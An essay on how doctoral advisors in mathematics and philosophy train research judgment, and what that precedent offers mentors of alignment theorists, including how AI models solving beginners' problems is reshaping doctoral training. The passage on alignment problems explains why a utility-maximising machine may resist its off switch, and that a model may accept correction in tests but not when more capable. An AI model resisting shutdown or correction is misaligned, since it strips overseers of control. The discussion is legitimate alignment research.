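# Doctoral supervision in pure mathematics and philosophy as a precedent for mentoring alignment theorists

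## What does an advisor do in fields without experiments?

A doctorate in pure mathematics or philosophy trains students in research over three to eight years and ends with a thesis, a long piece of original work that other academics judge. One academic, called the advisor, or in Britain the supervisor, takes responsibility for the student's research. Advisors in chemistry or biology do the same job, but their students also work in a laboratory, where they regularly learn from experiments that they were wrong. Students of mathematics and philosophy get little help of that kind, so a mistaken idea can last until somebody finds the flaw by thinking. Mathematicians do use computers to look for patterns, but a pattern that holds in a million cases may fail in the next one.

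People who mentor theorists in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, face a version of the same difficulty but have had much less time to learn how to deal with it.

### The doctorate in the United States

American students take courses first. In mathematics, these lead up to qualifying examinations, which test breadth. Harvard Department of Mathematics' *The Qualifying Exam* describes three papers, taken on consecutive afternoons and lasting three hours each. Every paper has one question from each of six subjects, and students have until the end of their second year to pass. The department adds that passing early is a poor predictor of the quality of the dissertation. It mostly shows that the student's undergraduate university had a broad mathematics programme.

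Other departments examine students differently. Brown Department of Mathematics' *Graduate Program Handbook* allows good coursework to replace the written exams, but also requires an exam on one advanced topic. The student reads for three or four months, largely alone, then lectures for 45 minutes and takes questions for up to 45 more. MIT Department of Mathematics' *Qualifying Exams* describes an oral exam on three topics before three faculty members. The examiner in the student's major topic most often becomes the advisor.

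Finding an advisor is the student's job, and at Brown most faculty want to see a student's work first-hand before they agree. Robert Lipshitz, a mathematician at the University of Oregon, writes in a guide for the Notices of the American Mathematical Society (2019) that students usually choose an advisor in their second or third year, often after reading courses with several candidates. They then spend about 30 hours a week for at least three years thinking about mathematics in the advisor's area. Some advisors meet their students several times a week and others a couple of times a year, but the average is roughly an hour a week. Most advisors supply the first research problem, which may or may not grow into the thesis problem, the question whose answer forms the core of the dissertation.

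Doing well in courses does not guarantee that a student can do independent research. Brown's Department of Mathematics still endorses a dean's 1972 statement that faculties have refused the doctorate to students who had satisfactory grades and had passed the preliminary examination but were judged unable to start independent research.

Doctoral training in philosophy follows the same outline. Under the Notre Dame Department of Philosophy's *Guide to Graduate Studies* (2026), students take fourteen seminars, with requirements in logic, the history of philosophy and fields such as ethics and metaphysics, and professors assess their term papers in writing. At the end of the second year, a faculty committee reads each student's whole file and decides who continues. In the third year, the student reads about 40 articles or chapters and defends views on them before four faculty members for ninety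 minutes. The student then writes a proposal, followed by a dissertation, which goes to a committee of at least four, including the advisor, before the student defends it in public.

### The doctorate in Britain

British doctoral students have normally finished their coursework before they start. Most of those at Cambridge's Department of Pure Mathematics and Mathematical Statistics enter after a fourth, master's-level year, according to the department's *PhD in Pure Mathematics and Mathematical Statistics*. The university classes the doctorate as entirely research and assesses it only by thesis and oral examination.

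The advisor is therefore involved from the beginning. At the University of Oxford, the mathematics department allocates an advisor before the student arrives (*DPhil in Mathematics*, 2024). The Cambridge DPMMS's *Research Student Handbook* (2018) describes a typical student spending the first year on reading, lectures and a "starter problem", the next 18 months on the main calculations, and the last six to nine months on writing. First-year students can expect to meet their advisor at least weekly. Philosophy students meet theirs much less often. Oxford's *DPhil in Philosophy* gives two meetings a term as the norm, or about six a year, towards a thesis of 75,000 words. Examiners interview the student at the end of the first and second years on an outline and some 5,000 words of writing.

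British doctorates are shorter than American ones. Oxford expects three to four years in both subjects, while most Harvard mathematicians take four or five and Notre Dame allows its philosophers eight. But the difference that matters most for training is who judges the dissertation. An American advisor sits on the committee that passes it. The University of Oxford's *Extract from the Policy and guidance on research degrees* (2024) separates examining from advising. It calls for two examiners, at least one of them from outside the university, and says the advisor should not be either. The outside examiner also may not be a recent research collaborator of the student. The advisor can tell the student how likely the dissertation is to pass, but the examiners are free to disagree.

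Barring advisors from voting on their own students' theses might just be good administrative practice in chemistry, but it matters more in philosophy, where the verdict on a thesis consists of what informed people think of it. An advisor who votes there is partly judging the thesis by the same taste that shaped it. The other three members of an American committee reduce that problem but don't remove it.

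### Research judgment, and what corrects it

Besides a thesis, the student should come away with research judgment, which is the ability to choose worthwhile problems, tell sound arguments from unsound ones, and know when to persist or give up. A student who chooses problems well will not spend a week extending a theorem to a slightly odder class of objects if the extension, though true, would interest no one. A student who can judge arguments will see that "every event has a cause" does not imply "there is one cause of every event." A student whose proof has broken down at the same step for eight months must judge whether to keep looking for a new trick or to suspect that the theorem is false and look for a counterexample.

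Laboratory experiments can correct some of a student's mistaken beliefs without relying on anyone's opinion. A biology student who believes that cells need a certain protein to divide can disable the gene for it. If the cells go on dividing, that is evidence against the belief, whatever the advisor thinks. The result is seldom conclusive, because the procedure itself may have failed, so students learn to run controls, which are parallel trials where they already know what should happen. Still, results come back in days or weeks, and a student gets a great many of them over a doctorate.

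In mathematics, proof checking takes over part of that work. Each step of a proof must follow from what came before, and any competent reader can look for one that does not. A single counterexample, a case that fits a claim's conditions but not its conclusion, refutes the claim. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards holds for the first forty values but fails at n = 40, where the sum is 1,681, or 41 × 41. Computers can also check a proof written in a suitable formal language, but students still have to develop the habit of checking. Cambridge DPMMS gives its students the final responsibility for checking that their work is free from error.

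Philosophers rely on objections from informed critics. Suppose someone proposes that knowledge is justified true belief. A critic replies with the example of a person who reads the correct time from a normally reliable clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person's belief is true and justified, yet it seems wrong to call it knowledge. The proposer can then add a condition or deny that the belief was justified. Departments build such exchanges into the degree. In Notre Dame's philosophy department, all four members of a committee must approve a dissertation proposal. If a member refuses, the student can either revise the proposal to satisfy the objections or, with permission, replace a single committee member. Doctoral students in philosophy at the University of Oxford can present a chapter for 45 minutes, hear a faculty member's commentary for 15 and answer questions for 30.

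Both kinds of check work on arguments that already exist, so they don't show whether a problem is worth choosing. A correct proof of a dull theorem passes, and so does a well-defended answer to a question that didn't merit four years of work. After eight months of failure, a student can hardly tell whether the theorem is false or the missing idea is two weeks away. Experiments don't show a biologist which question to ask either, but a run of null results is at least a reason to stop. The student therefore relies on the judgment of someone more experienced to choose problems and to decide when to give up on them, and this is the hardest part of the advisor's job to replace.

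### Tacit knowledge

The Harvard Department of Mathematics' *Guide to Graduate Studies* says that a student could in theory become a research mathematician with only a good library, but that in practice students acquire taste and a sense of what is important mainly through personal contact. It adds that there is no technique for teaching students to have ideas.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the best-known account of why this should be so. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* (Smith, 2003) starts from his remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the example of a cyclist who begins to tip and must steer towards the side of the fall, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α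 the angle of imbalance. Cyclists do this without the formula, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi argued that when teaching succeeds, the pupil has discovered by their own effort something that the teacher could not say. He thought the same of research, where no rules account for how anyone finds a good idea to start an inquiry. *Personal Knowledge* (1958) had already argued that apprentices pick up the rules of an art by watching and copying, including rules the master does not know, and that to do so they must to some extent give up criticising.

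Polanyi's idea fits what mathematicians report about themselves, but the evidence for it is thinner than its fame suggests. His best examples come from perception and bodily skills such as riding a bicycle, and they apply to thesis problems only by analogy. He also had a political motive. *On the Tacit Aspects of Science Pedagogy in Higher Education* (2017) traces the idea to his quarrel with Nikolai Bukharin, the Soviet politician who held that science would advance along the lines of the state's five-year plans. If nobody can write a skill down, no planner can direct it. The motive doesn't make the idea false, but it is a reason to want evidence from someone other than Polanyi.

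The surrender he asked of apprentices also has a drawback, because a student who copies uncritically copies the mistakes too. People in laboratories also learn by imitation. *Replication After Collins* (2025), an ethnography of psychologists repeating earlier studies, describes a research assistant who had to learn to be "strict and cold" in order to put participants under stress. She copied her supervisor, but she also worked with one participant after another and settled into the role after the first few. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), a study of how novices acquire tacit skills at work, describes independent trial and error as an inefficient substitute for a mentor. In fields without experiments it may be worse than inefficient, because learners don't always find out which of their attempts failed.

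One protection is to give students more than one person to copy. The National Academies' *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019) treats the old apprenticeship model as an attempt to reproduce the mentor's skills in the student, and notes that a single mentor is unlikely to meet all of a student's needs. Committees, outside examiners and seminars serve partly to give students other people to learn from.

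### Conceptual alignment work

In conceptual alignment work, researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, relying more on definitions, arguments and mathematics than on experiments on models. One of their problems is defining what it means for a system to have a goal. A natural first definition, that a system has a goal if its behaviour maximises some quantity, is too broad because it excludes nothing. Even a stone maximises a quantity that equals 1 when it lies still and 0 otherwise, and we can define a similar quantity for any behaviour. A better definition has to exclude the stone, include a chess program, and give a sensible answer for a chatbot that pursues an aim in one conversation and drops it in the next.

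Another problem is to define what it means for a machine to accept correction. Suppose designers build a machine to maximise some quantity U, and fit it with an off switch. If the machine expects more U from running than from being off, it has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch. The designers might add a bonus for being switched off. If the bonus is too large, the machine has a reason to get itself switched off. If the bonus makes the two outcomes exactly equal, the machine has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. The designers wanted a machine that leaves the decision to them, and it is surprisingly hard to write that down as something to maximise.

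A student can work on either problem with pencil and paper, and a mentor can check the reasoning, but a proof cannot establish whether the resulting definition captures what people mean by "goal" or "correction". Experiments on existing AI models help somewhat, since researchers can observe whether a model resists being switched off. But a model may accept correction in a test for reasons that would not hold in a more capable successor. The best evidence would come from systems that nobody has built yet, possibly at a stage when mistakes are hard to undo.

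This puts the mentor in a weaker position than a mathematics advisor, who has usually proved theorems that other people have checked. A mentor in conceptual alignment work may be admired for ideas that no one has been able to test, and so has less reason to trust the judgment they are passing on. Newcomers have had trouble getting even that guidance. *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), from the London AI safety company Conjecture, complained that the field's main online forum gave little feedback to established researchers and almost none to beginners, who had to ask other researchers for it and usually knew none. It also complained that students who did have mentors absorbed their assumptions about what the problem was and then struggled to explore very different approaches. This is the surrender Polanyi described, but here it is treated as a fault. The complaint deserves somewhat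 less weight because it is four years old and came with an announcement of Conjecture's own three-month training programme.

Mathematics and philosophy are natural precedents for conceptual alignment work because it takes its proofs from mathematics and much of its practice of raising objections from philosophy. If, as Conjecture thought, a lot of good work in the field needs only basic mathematics and philosophy, the doctorates are more useful as a way of training people than as a syllabus. They have also existed long enough to leave records of who advised whom, who finished, and what became of the students.

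The value of this precedent depends first on whether the training produces research judgment, or whether students who would have developed it anyway end up with good advisors. Lipshitz warns that the careers of an advisor's past students may reflect the advisor's selectivity more than anything else. If the training does produce judgment, the second question is whether it would still do so in months rather than years, with mentors whose own judgment has never been properly tested.

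## How do mathematics advisors choose a student's first problem?

Before assigning a first research problem, an advisor has to judge whether it is new, whether the student can solve it in the time available, and whether anyone will care about the answer. The second is the hardest to judge. If the advisor already knows that a method works, the problem is more or less solved, and if the advisor can't think of any method, the student may spend several years on it and fail. A good first problem is usually one where the advisor can see a method that should work but hasn't checked that it does.

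### Choosing a problem and handing it over

Advisors disagree about how much to help students choose a problem. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist at the University of California, San Diego, calls matching students with problems "a complicated and difficult art" in his *Notes for prospective PhD advisees* (2018). He reports that Hendrik Lenstra, another number theorist, won't suggest problems because he sees it as like suggesting whom his students should marry. In Kedlaya's experience, few students manage without help, so he keeps a list of questions that interest him and discusses with each student whether one would suit them.

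An advisor has to know the literature and other mathematicians' current work to check that a problem is new, because the answer may already exist in another field under another name or in a colleague's unfinished draft. Kedlaya encourages his students to ask other mathematicians for problems too, and several have worked on one that someone else suggested. A problem is more worth solving if the result would remove an obstacle that others have run into, or if the method is likely to work elsewhere, but a beginner rarely knows enough to judge either.

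Kedlaya usually suggests background reading along with the problem, and tailors the reading to what the student already knows. Undergraduates mostly learn a subject in logical order, but doctoral students often have to work with mathematics before learning the material it depends on. Kedlaya calls this learning "in reverse" and remembers finding it hard. He also likes students to have more than one project, and doesn't mind if some of the work stays out of the thesis. Other advisors offer three problems at once and wait to see which one the student keeps coming back to. With either approach, a student can still finish the degree if the advisor misjudges one problem.

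Accounts like this describe what advisors intend to do, which may differ from what their students experience. Kedlaya tells prospective students to ask his current and former students what working with him is like.

### A worked example

A problem about adding whole numbers shows what an advisor looks for. It began as a summer project for undergraduates, but the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers judged in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that one extension of it would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis.

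If you add the numbers in a set of k whole numbers in pairs, allowing a number to pair with itself, the count of different sums depends on the set. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} gives 7 sums, which are the whole numbers from 0 to 6. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} gives 10, because no two pairs have the same sum. The smallest possible count is 2k − 1, the largest is k(k + 1)/2, and every count in between also occurs. For k = 4, {0, 1, 2, 4} gives 8 and {0, 1, 3, 4} gives 9.

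Adding three numbers at a time is less tidy. With three numbers to choose from, {0, 1, 2} gives 7 sums, {0, 1, 3} gives 9 and {0, 1, 4} gives 10, but no set gives 8. Shifting a set to start at 0 and then dividing out any common factor doesn't change the count, so we only need to consider sets {0, a, b}, where b is the largest number and a and b have no common factor. The count is 7 if b is 2, 9 if b is 3, and 10 if b is larger. A student could find this in an afternoon. Mel Nathanson, an American number theorist, had raised the general question of which counts can occur when you add h numbers at a time from a set of k.

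Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, spent a summer on that question at a research programme for undergraduates in Duluth. He found a complete answer for every h, provided k is large enough. Mathematicians often accept a condition like that in a first result because it lets them leave small cases that behave oddly for later work.

The natural next question is how large the numbers in the sets have to be. For pairs, Nathanson had shown that numbers below 2^k are enough to produce every possible count, and he asked whether smaller ones would do. When k is 20, 2^k is already more than a million. His argument in effect combines evenly spaced numbers, which give few different sums, with powers of 2, which give as many as possible. But powers of 2 are larger than necessary. Mathematicians have long known of Sidon sets, whose pairs all have different sums, with members no larger than about k². Using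 one of these instead lowers the bound from 2^k to a multiple of k². The bound can't be much smaller, because k(k + 1)/2 different sums have to fit between 0 and twice the largest number.

For larger h, the building blocks are harder to construct because they need a controlled number of coincidences among their sums. Rajagopal had used powers of a number m, where m copies of one power add up to the next, but these also grow exponentially. A routine modification of his argument lowers the bound from exponential in k to exponential in roughly the square root of k. An advisor would see this as a modest but new fallback result, within reach of a student who had properly understood the earlier paper.

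The better result needs an idea, which is to choose much smaller numbers u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, with no accidental coincidences among their short sums, and put m × u₁, m × u₂ and the rest into the set beside them. Each pair, such as u₁ and m × u₁, then supplies one required coincidence, since m copies of u₁ add up to m × u₁. This gives a bound of about k to the power 10h³. For h = 3 that is k²⁷⁰, while the best known lower limit is about k³, which leaves another student plenty of room to improve the bound.

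ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a model from OpenAI, found these improvements, rather than a student. It improved the bound for pairs in 17 minutes and produced both results for larger h in under two hours. Gowers contributed no mathematics, but he passed on a question from Rajagopal about what kind of set might work. Rajagopal said he would have been very proud to find the idea after a week or two of thought.

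### When the student gets stuck

Kedlaya tries to meet his students about once a week, when his travel allows. The student spends much of a meeting at a blackboard, explaining the latest attempt while the advisor looks for the step that fails. Manuel Rivera, a mathematician at Purdue University, warns his students in *Statement on AI usage for PhD students* (2026) that he will question every claim they rely on until they can justify it from first principles.

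An advisor who sees how to make progress on a problem has to decide how much to reveal. Suppose a student knows Nathanson's proof for pairs and can't get below 2^k. A good hint would be to ask which property of the powers of 2 the proof needs. This would leave the student something to discover, whereas telling them to use a Sidon set would finish the problem and teach very little. The question is useful because, as Gowers remarks, the improvement becomes obvious only once someone has redescribed the proof in terms of that property.

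The advisor can also simplify the problem, for instance by fixing h at 3 or letting the student assume that k is large. But the simpler problem may leave out whatever made the original hard, and pairs are a poor model for larger h for this reason. Gowers at first thought the difficulty with larger h was not knowing which counts occur. Rajagopal, who had spent a summer on the question, explained that his own theorem settled that, and that the real difficulty was constructing the sets, which needs more and more adjustable quantities as h grows. If Gowers could misjudge what was difficult about a problem close to his own field, an advisor working further from their own field could easily simplify a problem in a way that removes the difficulty.

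Sometimes the advisor has to replace the problem. This is an easy decision if somebody else publishes the solution or finds a counterexample, but a much harder one if the student has worked for six months without even a partial result. Kedlaya's notes give no rule for this, and there is probably no general one. An advisor who has failed at similar problems will probably recognise sooner that a problem needs replacing. A student who already has a second project under way loses less by switching.

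### Who can afford to give problems away?

A chemistry student's experiments usually contribute to the advisor's own research, but supervising mathematics students takes a lot of time and often leaves the advisor with fewer publications. The American Mathematical Society (2015) explained in *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* that advisors often give students problems that the advisors would otherwise have solved and published themselves. Advisors seldom put their names on the resulting papers, even when they have contributed a good deal.

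That is a bad trade for anyone without tenure, the permanent post that American universities award largely for published research. The AMS found that at most 3% of the advisors of students who earned mathematics doctorates between mid-2003 and mid-2004 were untenured. Untenured mathematicians made up 16% of the tenure-eligible faculty in those departments, so they were at most about a sixth as likely as their tenured colleagues to be the advisor of a new doctor. The figures are more than twenty years old, and they probably miss some early advising, because a mathematician who took on a student before getting tenure might well have had it by the time the student finished. But the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

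Beginners therefore depend on established mathematicians who have problems to spare. People who started recently remember best what it was like and may know the newest methods, but they mostly don't supply problems officially. Older students sometimes do so unofficially. One young mathematician traces a first paper to an older graduate student who needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations extending an earlier result. The older student then became a mentor for the rest of the doctorate.

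If an AI model can solve a problem in an hour, an advisor gives up much less by handing it to a student, but the student also gets much less from solving it.

### Gentle problems and AI

Gowers tested ChatGPT on Nathanson's questions because some of them were probably not very hard. A paper that introduces a new quantity tends to raise more questions than its author has time to think about for even a week each. Such papers were therefore a good source of gentle problems, meaning unsolved problems that an advisor expects a beginner to be able to solve. Gowers thinks solving one is enormously encouraging for a beginner, who has then proved something officially new.

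Language models are also good at solving neglected problems with fairly easy solutions. By May 2026, mathematicians were telling Gowers that if people had simply missed an easy argument, a model had a good chance of finding it. The gentle problems an advisor looked for were by then much the same as those a model could solve in an afternoon. Gowers concluded that training beginners had just become harder, since if models can solve gentle problems, giving one to a student "is no longer an option", and a newcomer would have to prove something that a model could not in order to contribute to mathematics.

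Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, quoted these remarks a few days later and added a forecast in *A paradigm shift in mathematics* (2026): within six to twelve months, any doctoral student could produce a perfectly good thesis in a week. The six-month mark has now passed. In October, Etingof and Gerovitch wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. At that rate, a thesis in a week no longer seems far-fetched, at least for students with access to the best models.

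Gowers qualified his conclusion in two ways. First, students can use the models too, so they only need to prove something that a model could not prove alone. Second, his own field, combinatorics, starts from definite questions, whereas in other areas mathematicians explore a group of related ideas and need to recognise which observations are interesting. He did not know how well models would do that, and he expected his comments to go out of date within months. In October OpenAI released about 722 papers by its models. Tsingos (2026) reports in *Math Is Still Worth Studying in the Age of AI* that they covered nearly every branch of mathematics. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin lamented that the release had solved every problem he was working on. The release makes it unlikely that a student can avoid competing with models by choosing a field other than combinatorics, though it doesn't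 settle whether models can distinguish interesting ideas from dull ones.

Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, makes the more general point that correct proofs of hard results used to be scarce and are becoming abundant. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, draw on his account to argue that doctoral programmes, like journals and prizes, developed around rewarding scarce proofs. On this view, solving problems was always a proxy for understanding and no longer works as one. Tao nevertheless told an audience at Harvard in November that the future is "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026).

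Students have more to lose than Fields medallists. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs. About 85% were graduate students, and the respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

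That figure may overstate students' worry. Brandenberger and colleagues, who describe the survey as an informal temperature check, distributed the form through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried students may have been more likely to fill it in. Students who reported a lower chance of staying also hadn't necessarily decided to leave. On the other hand, almost all the answers came in before OpenAI released its papers on 6 October, which are unlikely to have reassured students.

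In the written answers, one respondent reported having already dropped at least two projects because a model might solve a well-known conjecture after a student had spent two months on it. Another said it was no longer possible to publish partial results, since someone might soon publish the whole solution. If that is right, students lose the fallback result that makes an ambitious problem safe to attempt. Others had stopped talking about unfinished work. In one case, a visiting student heard a research group present a problem, then privately sent the group's head an AI-generated proof. Another respondent thought authors could no longer safely mention open problems or future directions in their papers. Advisors have found many of their gentle problems in those passages, so secrecy may shrink the supply further, even in areas where models can't yet solve such problems.

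These are individual complaints, and other respondents were pleased. Some said they got stuck less often, or no longer had to wait to meet their advisor to clear up a question about a paper. One rated AI as at least as helpful as the advisor. Another found it helpful in some ways but had missed obvious ideas because they weren't on the model's list of suggestions.

### The rival responses

Twenty-four mathematicians met at Harvard on 17 and 18 September for the *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026), held by the university's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA). They heard from a panel of graduate students and postdocs, and drew up recommendations as a starting point for each department's own discussions. In October, 32 mathematicians attended a second meeting, on research more broadly. CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls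 on universities and funders to put the training and funding of young mathematicians first, and to change what they reward, because the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work is changing fast.

The simplest response to AI's ability to solve beginners' problems is to set harder ones. Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), written by a group of researchers in symplectic geometry, in effect recommends this. The group wants advisors to check whether AI can quickly solve a problem before proposing it, just as they would check the recent literature. It also expects thesis topics to become more open-ended and to demand more independence and breadth from students. The check is quick, and advisors would be foolish to skip it. But a doctorate lasts at least three years, and next year's models may solve a problem that today's can't.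 Harder problems also lose the main virtue of gentle ones, which is that a beginner can solve them, and an open-ended research programme doesn't help a student who can't yet prove a modest lemma.

Students could instead write their theses with AI, as Gowers suggests. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, Etingof (2026) tells young mathematicians to make the most of AI to learn more mathematics. A student working this way could attempt problems that used to be out of reach and would practise skills that mathematicians will presumably need. The symplectic geometers add that students should keep a record of their prompts and the answers, declare what they used, and master every result they include. Access is a practical worry, since 62% of the 181 survey respondents who used a paid subscription paid for it themselves.

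Koberda (2026), a mathematician at the University of Virginia, raises a deeper objection in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*. A strong thesis used to be good evidence that its author had technical skill, persistence and some judgment. Now a reader can't tell from the document who did the thinking, even if the student never used AI. Koberda adds that it may take little expertise to get a subtly wrong argument from a model but years of training to find the error. Students who give AI the hard parts too early may therefore never learn to check its work. He proposes that students train partly on their own and partly with AI.

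Rivera leans further towards working without AI. He requires his students to disclose any use of it, strongly recommends that they limit it, and suggests that they think about a question on their own before looking even at the literature. He thinks mathematical maturity comes from being confused, following dead ends and finding a way out. Several survey respondents agreed. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountains, which a person can cross safely without learning what the valley is like. But students who abstain are at a disadvantage when others don't. One who avoided AI in order to learn noticed that classmates who used it had more publications, and worried about the job market. Another said they would gladly follow a field-wide agreement to limit AI but felt unable to hold back alone. Only departments and hiring committees can keep students from losing out when they follow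 an advisor's limits on AI.

Glickenstein, who teaches at the University of Arizona, would keep the existing exams and theses but use them to test judgment more directly (*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, 2026). Students might have to find the flaw in a proof, supply a missing assumption, or explain what fails without it and what they would try next. He would normally keep AI out of timed qualifying exams, but would allow it in dissertations if the committee approves and the student discloses its use and independently verifies its output. Etingof and Gerovitch go further and want both graduate programmes and employers to rely more on talks, discussion, oral exams and collaborative work, and to stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability.

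Oral examination takes a lot of faculty time, and some good mathematicians are slow or nervous speakers. It also can't directly show whether a student would choose good problems over the next ten years. But it addresses the weakness Koberda identified, because a student who doesn't understand a proof will have trouble defending it for two hours. It also works well with periods of unaided study. If examiners give credit for understanding, a gentle problem no longer has to be unsolved. An advisor could give a beginner Nathanson's question about pairs, which ChatGPT has already settled, ask for a month's work without AI or the literature, and then examine the result in person.

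The student in that case would learn most of what a gentle problem used to teach, but would miss the thrill of being the first to know something, which Gowers regarded as much of the problem's value. No one knows whether students will work as hard without that thrill. These proposals are all less than a year old, so no student has completed a doctorate under any of them.

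## How do students learn to choose problems of their own?

A student who solves a problem their advisor supplied has shown skill and persistence, but not the ability to choose such a problem. After the doctorate, nobody is responsible for telling them that a problem is too hard or too dull.

In mathematics, students usually learn to choose problems gradually. A finished proof leaves loose ends, such as a condition that may be unnecessary or a method that might work on a neighbouring problem. At first the advisor points these out. Later the student notices them first and the advisor comments on which to pursue. By the end, a successful student has a list of questions and knows one or two methods better than almost anyone. That is enough to start a research programme, a series of problems in which each solution helps with the next. Johan de Jong, a mathematician at Columbia University, tells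 prospective students that the initial problem doesn't matter too much, because something interesting will come of working hard on it. But he also says that an intuition for the right question is hard to learn and to teach.

### How mathematicians pick problems

Misfeldt and Johansen (2015), in *Research mathematicians' practices in selecting mathematical problems*, interviewed 13 pure mathematicians in Denmark, all men with tenured posts. They first asked how the mathematicians start work on a problem. The first four all talked instead about how to find one, so the researchers added a question about that and interviewed nine more. Most interviews lasted between 30 minutes and an hour, and the researchers drew their categories from the transcripts rather than fixing them beforehand.

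The mathematicians rarely gave personal interest as their only reason for choosing a problem. They also wanted a realistic chance of a result. One said that most problems are hopelessly difficult and many of the rest are uninteresting, so few are worth searching for. Almost all found new problems by continuing earlier work. One had learned a new tool as a doctoral student, written a successful paper with it, and used it as his main tool ever since.

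The only outside influence that came up in every interview was what other mathematicians would find interesting. One man's advisor had told him several times that nobody will make the effort to understand results they don't care about. Another man had paused a line of research after trouble publishing it, although he and his collaborator found it very interesting. *Values of problem choice and communication*, the abstract of a related talk, adds that a few locally leading figures are particularly influential. Most of the 13 interviewees said they paid little attention to funding or applications.

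These mathematicians found being stuck frustrating and dangerous, although some writers on mathematics education describe it as an honourable state from which people learn. Most of the mathematicians worked on several problems at once so that they could make progress on at least one.

People may misreport how they made their choices, and the study left out anyone whose career had ended because of bad ones. Still, the answers about colleagues are fairly believable, since admitting to following other people's interests is less flattering than claiming curiosity.

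### Fermat or elliptic curves?

Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, had wanted to prove it since childhood. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. As a doctoral student in the 1970s, he instead worked with his advisor, John Coates, on elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − x. According to the Abel Prize (2016) biography of Wiles, the two made the first progress on a central conjecture about these curves by proving it in certain special cases.

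Personal interest was the only one of Misfeldt and Johansen's criteria that favoured Fermat's Last Theorem. Research on elliptic curves continued work that Coates already knew well, offered special cases that a student could finish, and interested other number theorists. Wiles told NOVA, the American television series, that the trouble with working on Fermat was that you could spend years getting nowhere.

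In 1986 Ken Ribet showed that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which connects elliptic curves with highly symmetric functions called modular forms. Andrew Wiles had already worked on both elliptic curves and modular forms. The conjecture also mattered to number theorists for its own sake, so partial progress would be useful even if Fermat's Last Theorem stayed unproved. Wiles began working on the conjecture and published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995.

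The criteria explain why a sensible person might avoid Fermat's Last Theorem in 1975 and attempt it in 1986. Wiles could not have decided to go ahead from the criteria alone, because many number theorists thought Taniyama–Shimura was itself out of reach. He had to judge how much risk a proof was worth. By his own test, a problem is good if working on it produces interesting mathematics, even if you never solve it.

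### Why there is no single measure of good mathematics

A student who applies Wiles's test must still decide which mathematics is interesting. Terence Tao's 2007 essay *What is good mathematics?* lists 21 things that "good" can mean, including solving a major problem, inventing a technique, explaining a subject clearly, and proving a lemma that others will use repeatedly. He sees no obvious way to rank them. A new field may most need conjectures and experiments, while an older one may need simpler proofs of its main theorems. Mathematicians also have different talents, and each school attracts people who already like its approach. Pursuing one quality at the expense of the rest can harm a field. For instance, its members may keep generalising results with no sense of direction, or pile up conjectures that nobody can hope to prove.

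Tao's main example is Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however small, contains evenly spaced sequences, like 5, 11, 17, 23, of every finite length. After Endre Szemerédi proved it, other mathematicians found three very different proofs, each of which contributed something that a count of solved problems would miss. Hillel Furstenberg's proof led to generalisations that, when Tao wrote, often had no elementary proof. Gowers's proof gave much better estimates of how soon the sequences must appear. For the third proof, a group of mathematicians extended a tool for studying large networks, which Szemerédi had invented while proving the theorem.

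Tao and Ben Green later drew on several of these approaches to prove that the primes, which are too sparse for Szemerédi's theorem to cover, also contain evenly spaced sequences of every length. They used a construction from a paper that its authors had retracted because of an unrelated error, so a flawed paper can still contribute to later, fully rigorous work.

Tao tentatively suggests that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to other kinds, so the 21 qualities may be aspects of a single one. His one example can't establish that, especially since it is a famous success that he chose with hindsight and took part in. Elegant theorems that led nowhere rarely become case studies. The logician Harvey Friedman (2014) objected more broadly, in *good math*, that Tao was extremely positive about mathematical culture and saw no need to reform it.

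A more practical difficulty is that a student could use a list like Tao's to defend almost any project. *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022) points out that work counts as good on such a list if it meets any one criterion. Tao's partial answer is that a field's current state determines which qualities it needs most, but it takes experience to see what a field needs.

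Tao has since become less confident that the different kinds of success go together. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he warns that pursuing any one of them too hard, which AI makes easier, could cause them to diverge.

An advisor therefore can't teach taste as a scoring rule, but can make a student say which quality a problem offers and whether the field is short of it. A student who proposed a fifth proof of Szemerédi's theorem would have to explain what it would give people that the other four don't. Students also need to hear from mathematicians who weigh the qualities differently. In a 1999 survey of 4,114 American doctoral students, however, only 40.0% of those in mathematics had a second faculty mentor, compared with 59.4% overall (Golde and Dore, 2001, *At Cross Purposes*). Mathematics had the lowest share of the 11 subjects covered.

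### Narrowing a topic in philosophy

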